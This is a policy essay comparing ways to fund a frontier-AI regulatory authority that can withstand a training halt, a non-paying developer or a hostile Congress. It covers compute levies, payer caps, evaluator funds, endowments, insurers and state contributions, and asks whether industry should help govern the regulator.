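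The court did not strike down the fee itself, and it left the annulled decisions in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake, so the Commission kept its income. Another court could have ordered immediate refunds, which would be dangerous for an authority during a halt. Writing the whole fee formula into the law would leave developers less to challenge.

Meta also complained that a platform with no profits pays nothing, however many users it has, because the law caps the fee according to net income. Profitable platforms then have to cover the difference. The same cap would work badly for AI, because a developer can spend billions of dollars training models, make a loss, and so pay nothing.

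### A levy on last year's computing

Spending on computing is a better basis for the levy, since every frontier developer needs a lot of computing power. Suppose the five developers spent $60 billion on computing last year, in shares of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. To raise $300 million, the authority would charge each developer 0.5% of what it spent. The largest would owe $120 million and the smallest $15 million. Developers that own their data centres would have to count the cost of running them as computing spending. Otherwise, they could avoid the levy by not renting.

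If the authority ordered a 12-month halt on January 1, developers would still owe the full $300 million that year, because their bills would be based on the previous year's spending. But if the halt cut spending on computing by half, a fixed rate of 0.5% would raise only $150 million the following year, when the authority would be deciding which projects could safely restart.

The law should therefore fix the total and let the rate vary. In this example the rate would rise to 1% for a year and then fall again. The SEC already sets its fees for registering securities this way. According to Mayer Brown's *SEC Filing Fees Are Decreasing To $87.00 Per Million Dollars!* (2026), the SEC has a collection target that rises with inflation, and each year it sets the rate that should raise that amount. For fiscal 2027 the target rose by 3.5%, to $919 million, while the rate fell by 37%. The SEC's system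 is a precedent only for the formula, because Congress still votes on the SEC's budget.

A reserve equal to two years' spending would be $600 million. If developers built it up over five years, they would owe $420 million a year instead of $300 million. But if a halt came at the end of the second year, the reserve would hold only $240 million, enough for less than ten months. Congress could avoid this by lending the authority the full reserve at the start and having it repay the loan from the levy.

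If the largest developer refused to pay its $120 million, the reserve could replace the money for five years while the authority sued. If Congress blocked the whole levy, the reserve would last two years, long enough for voters to elect a new House of Representatives. Congress could also take the reserve. For years it diverted part of the fees that inventors paid to the Patent Office to other uses.

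### Should there be a cap on the largest payer?

A regulator that gets 40% of its income from one developer seems dangerously dependent on it. The law might therefore limit any one payer to 25%, but others would then have to pay the difference.

| Developer | Share of computing | Bill without a cap | Share with a cap | Bill with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $120 million | 25% | $75 million |
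| B | 25% | $75 million | 25% | $75 million |
| C | 20% | $60 million | 25% | $75 million |
| D | 10% | $30 million | 16.7% | $50 million |
| E | 5% | $15 million | 8.3% | $25 million |

Capping A leaves 15% of the budget unpaid. Dividing that among the others in proportion to their computing pushes B over the 25% cap, and dividing B's excess pushes C over as well. With all three at the cap, D and E cover the remaining quarter of the budget. D uses twice as much computing as E, so D pays 16.7% and E pays 8.3%, each two-thirds more than before the cap.

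The cap produces odder results when a developer leaves. If B closed, each of the four remaining developers would have to pay exactly 25% of the budget. E's bill would triple to $75 million, the same as A's, although A uses eight times as much computing. With three developers, the authority could collect at most 75% of its budget.

In return, the cap reduces the most the authority could lose from one refusal, from $120 million a year to $75 million. A two-year reserve can cover either amount, and it is the better protection because the cap makes it more expensive to compete with the largest developer. A law that kept the cap could have taxpayers cover A's missing $45 million, but the authority would then depend on Congress for 15% of its budget.

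### Charging the companies that sell computing

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026), who has worked at the White House budget office, proposes a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI under a federal supervisor. It would be funded by charging computing providers, the companies that rent out the machines on which developers train and run AI. Thomas expects providers to pass the cost on to all their customers. The charge would then also cover foreign models running on American machines, and no single developer would have much power over the budget.

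Thomas's levy would have a legal minimum and maximum, both set as percentages of spending on computing. The PCAOB had no such minimum to protect it when the SEC cut its budget. The minimum would give only partial protection, because he would also let the supervisor approve the budget, and a hostile supervisor could leave the money unspent.

Setting the levy's limits as percentages of customers' spending on computing is risky because a halt could reduce that spending. Suppose the authority needs $300 million a year, customers spend $200 billion, and the limits are 0.1% and 0.2%, so the levy can raise between $200 million and $400 million. If a halt cut spending to $120 billion, the levy could raise at most $240 million, which is $60 million too little. If spending instead tripled, the levy would raise at least $600 million, twice what the authority needs. Limits set in dollars that rise with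 inflation, or as percentages of average spending over five years, would avoid most of these swings.

Computing providers are also less independent of developers than public companies are of their auditors' inspector. Google sells computing and trains frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in frontier developers. Charging these providers spreads the bill more widely, but all three would still want a halt on training to end because they would sell less computing during it.

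### A fund that hires the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund for the private bodies that would evaluate AI systems.

1. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified.
2. A separately governed fund administrator bills AI companies in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation they are likely to need.
3. Evaluators submit plans for each job. An independent committee checks their technical quality before comparing costs, then assigns the work.
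4. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes each agreed stage, whatever the evaluator finds.

A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Of the AI proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors became far more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them. The committee could match evaluators to difficult jobs better than Gujarat's random draw, although evaluators would then have a reason to please the committee. Evaluators would get no bonus for accuracy, but those whose work did well in later quality checks would be more likely to get new assignments.

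Kalkar and colleagues would let the administrator sue companies that didn't pay. They would also set aside a reserve for repeat tests and emergencies, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. But bills based on expected evaluation work would shrink during a long halt, because developers would have few new models to test.

The fund would also pay only for evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues treat the findings as evidence for regulators and courts, so ordering a halt and checking that nobody was training in secret would fall to a different body, which would need its own income.

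The PCAOB's levy and the FDA's user fees have both been cited as models for the law. The PCAOB's levy is the better model, because the FDA's fees expire every five years and drug companies help negotiate the terms of renewal.

### An endowment

Developers could instead pay once and give up control of the money. Meta did something like this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta initially put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and cannot withdraw it. The trust holds the board members' contracts, which nobody can end early without the trustees' consent.

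That arrangement protects individual members well, but the money eventually runs out. Meta has occasionally added money to the trust, and the board could not continue without these additions. For an AI authority funded this way, the date the trust ran out would work like the expiry date on the FDA's fees.

A permanent endowment would avoid this but would have to be much larger. If the authority spent 4% of it each year, the endowment would need to be $7.5 billion, or $1.5 billion from each of five developers. Each share is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its July 2026 rate, but it might be a heavy burden for a smaller developer.

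The authority would also have to invest the money carefully. A broad fund of American shares includes many companies that depend on AI, so a halt could reduce the endowment's value just when the authority needed it. Government bonds would be safer, but if they returned only 2% a year after inflation, the endowment would have to be $15 billion. And if testing became much more expensive, even a well-invested endowment could become too small.

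Congress would find it hard to seize a private trust, but it could still repeal the authority's power to order a halt. Developers would then be free to ignore the authority, however well funded it was.

### Payment by insurers

Insurers lose money when the things they insure cause harm, so they have a reason to pay for accurate tests. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars, crashes them and publishes the results. Carmakers do not choose the tester or pay it for a rating. An insurer covering an AI developer's liabilities might welcome a halt, since it would reduce the chance of a large claim.

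Car crashes are common, though, and each one costs an insurer a limited amount. An AI disaster might cost far more than any policy would pay. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year, while society expects to lose $2 billion. The insurer would therefore pay at most $10 million a year for tests that removed the danger, or 0.5% of what those tests would be worth to society.

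Insurers can also decline to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They would also require frontier developers that sell to governments to have explicit cover. Without such a requirement, insurers could leave the market, perhaps after the first serious accident, and stop paying for the authority. Insurers could sensibly pay for some testing, but an authority should not depend on them for its funding.

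### Contributions from governments

An authority covering several countries could charge their governments, which would help when developers move their training abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries are not making or keeping chemical weapons. Member states owe both bodies yearly contributions based mostly on the size of their economies, and a country still owes the same amount if inspectors accuse it of cheating.

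The United Nations scale, which both bodies adapt, caps any country's share at 22%. Only the United States reaches the cap, so the other members pay more than they otherwise would, like the smaller developers in the example of the 25% cap.

The limit did not stop the United States from using its money as leverage. In 2002 it accused the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement, campaigned to remove him, and warned that it might withhold its contribution. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstaining, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

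The country with the most to lose from a halt would probably also be the AI authority's largest contributor. Members of the IAEA and the OPCW can lose their votes if they fall two years behind on their contributions, but this is a mild penalty for a country that wants the organisation to stop working. If the United States owed 22% of a $300 million budget and refused to pay, the authority would lose $66 million a year and have no practical way to collect it.

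### The options in a crisis

| Option | A 12-month halt | A payer refuses | A hostile legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year appropriation | Safe until the grant runs out | Companies pay nothing, so they can't refuse | Can cancel the money |
| Levy on developers, with a two-year reserve | Safe if the law fixes the total | The reserve gives the authority years to sue | Must change the law, but officials may still cut the budget |
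| Levy on computing providers | Safe unless the maximum percentage is too low | The authority can sue, but a few providers may matter a great deal | A legal minimum gives some protection |
| Pooled fund for evaluators | The reserve helps, but later bills may shrink | The administrator can sue | Must change the law, but officials may still cut the budget |
| Endowment | Safe if it avoids AI investments | Developers have already paid, unless it needs topping up | Can repeal the authority's powers more easily than it can take the money |
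| Insurers | They may welcome the halt | They can stop insuring AI | Can drop any requirement to buy insurance |
| Governments | Safe | Losing one large country could cause a crisis | Can withhold its own country's share |

The developer levy with a reserve holds up best in the cases of a halt and a refusal. No option is safe from the legislature, since a determined majority can abolish almost any regulator. A funding law can at most make this slow and public, and repealing a levy would attract more attention than cutting a grant.

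### If industry pays, should industry run it?

Thomas wants frontier developers to help govern the body that regulates them. He estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year each, and he doubts that Congress would ever pay civil servants that much. A hundred of them would cost $100 million, a third of the hypothetical authority's budget. He also thinks that industry experts can write rules faster than a government agency because they know the technology firsthand.

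Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. New independent members would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor would decide which companies had to join. In his earlier essay, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, he accepts that capture is a real danger but argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A formal body would at least give outsiders a role.

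The nuclear industry offers some support for this view. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor owners created an institute whose experts inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits the institute with making reactors safer and more profitable. But the institute has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so its record is weak evidence of how well an industry would regulate itself without a strong public agency.

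Writers at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, want public oversight to come first. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a limited role for self-regulatory organizations but does not want them to replace public regulation. Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, warns that companies can use safety as a "moat" against competitors, and that a focus on extinction may distract from harms already happening. To Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018 seemed intended mainly to head off government scrutiny. Meta's Oversight Board dates from those years.

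Thomas could reply that public regulators are also easy to capture or starve of funds, as Fannie Mae's regulator was. Like Gadinis, he values a private board because the president could not dismiss its members. But the PCAOB shows that a private board can still be vulnerable to the government. It is a private nonprofit with industry funding and higher pay than the civil service, yet a government agency replaced most of its board in one day and cut its leaders' pay by about half. Thomas would guard against such dismissals by letting only the board remove its members.

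Much of Thomas's case supports industry funding rather than industry control. Congress could fund a public agency through a levy and exempt it from the usual salary limits. Thomas concedes this but thinks Congress would not do it. That is partly too pessimistic, because American bank supervisors already charge the industry and set their own pay scales, though their salaries are nowhere near $1 million. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress should create a new expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection. Such an agency would have a wider view than a body for a few frontier developers, but Congress would probably take longer to create it.

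The argument about speed also depends on a strong public agency. Thomas admits that an industry body might write only the minimum rules, so he wants a supervisor that can impose its own rules if the body misses a deadline.

The supervisor's funding may matter most for a halt. Under Thomas's plan, the industry body would test models before release and impose lighter penalties, while the supervisor would respond to major violations, including by suspending models already in use. His levy would pay for the industry body, but he would build the supervisor out of CAISI, which depends on appropriations. A hostile Congress could therefore leave the industry body's $1 million engineers in place and cut the budget of the officials who would have to act on their warnings. To prevent this, Congress would have to let the levy pay for the supervisor too, just as reactor owners' fees pay for the Nuclear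 Regulatory Commission.
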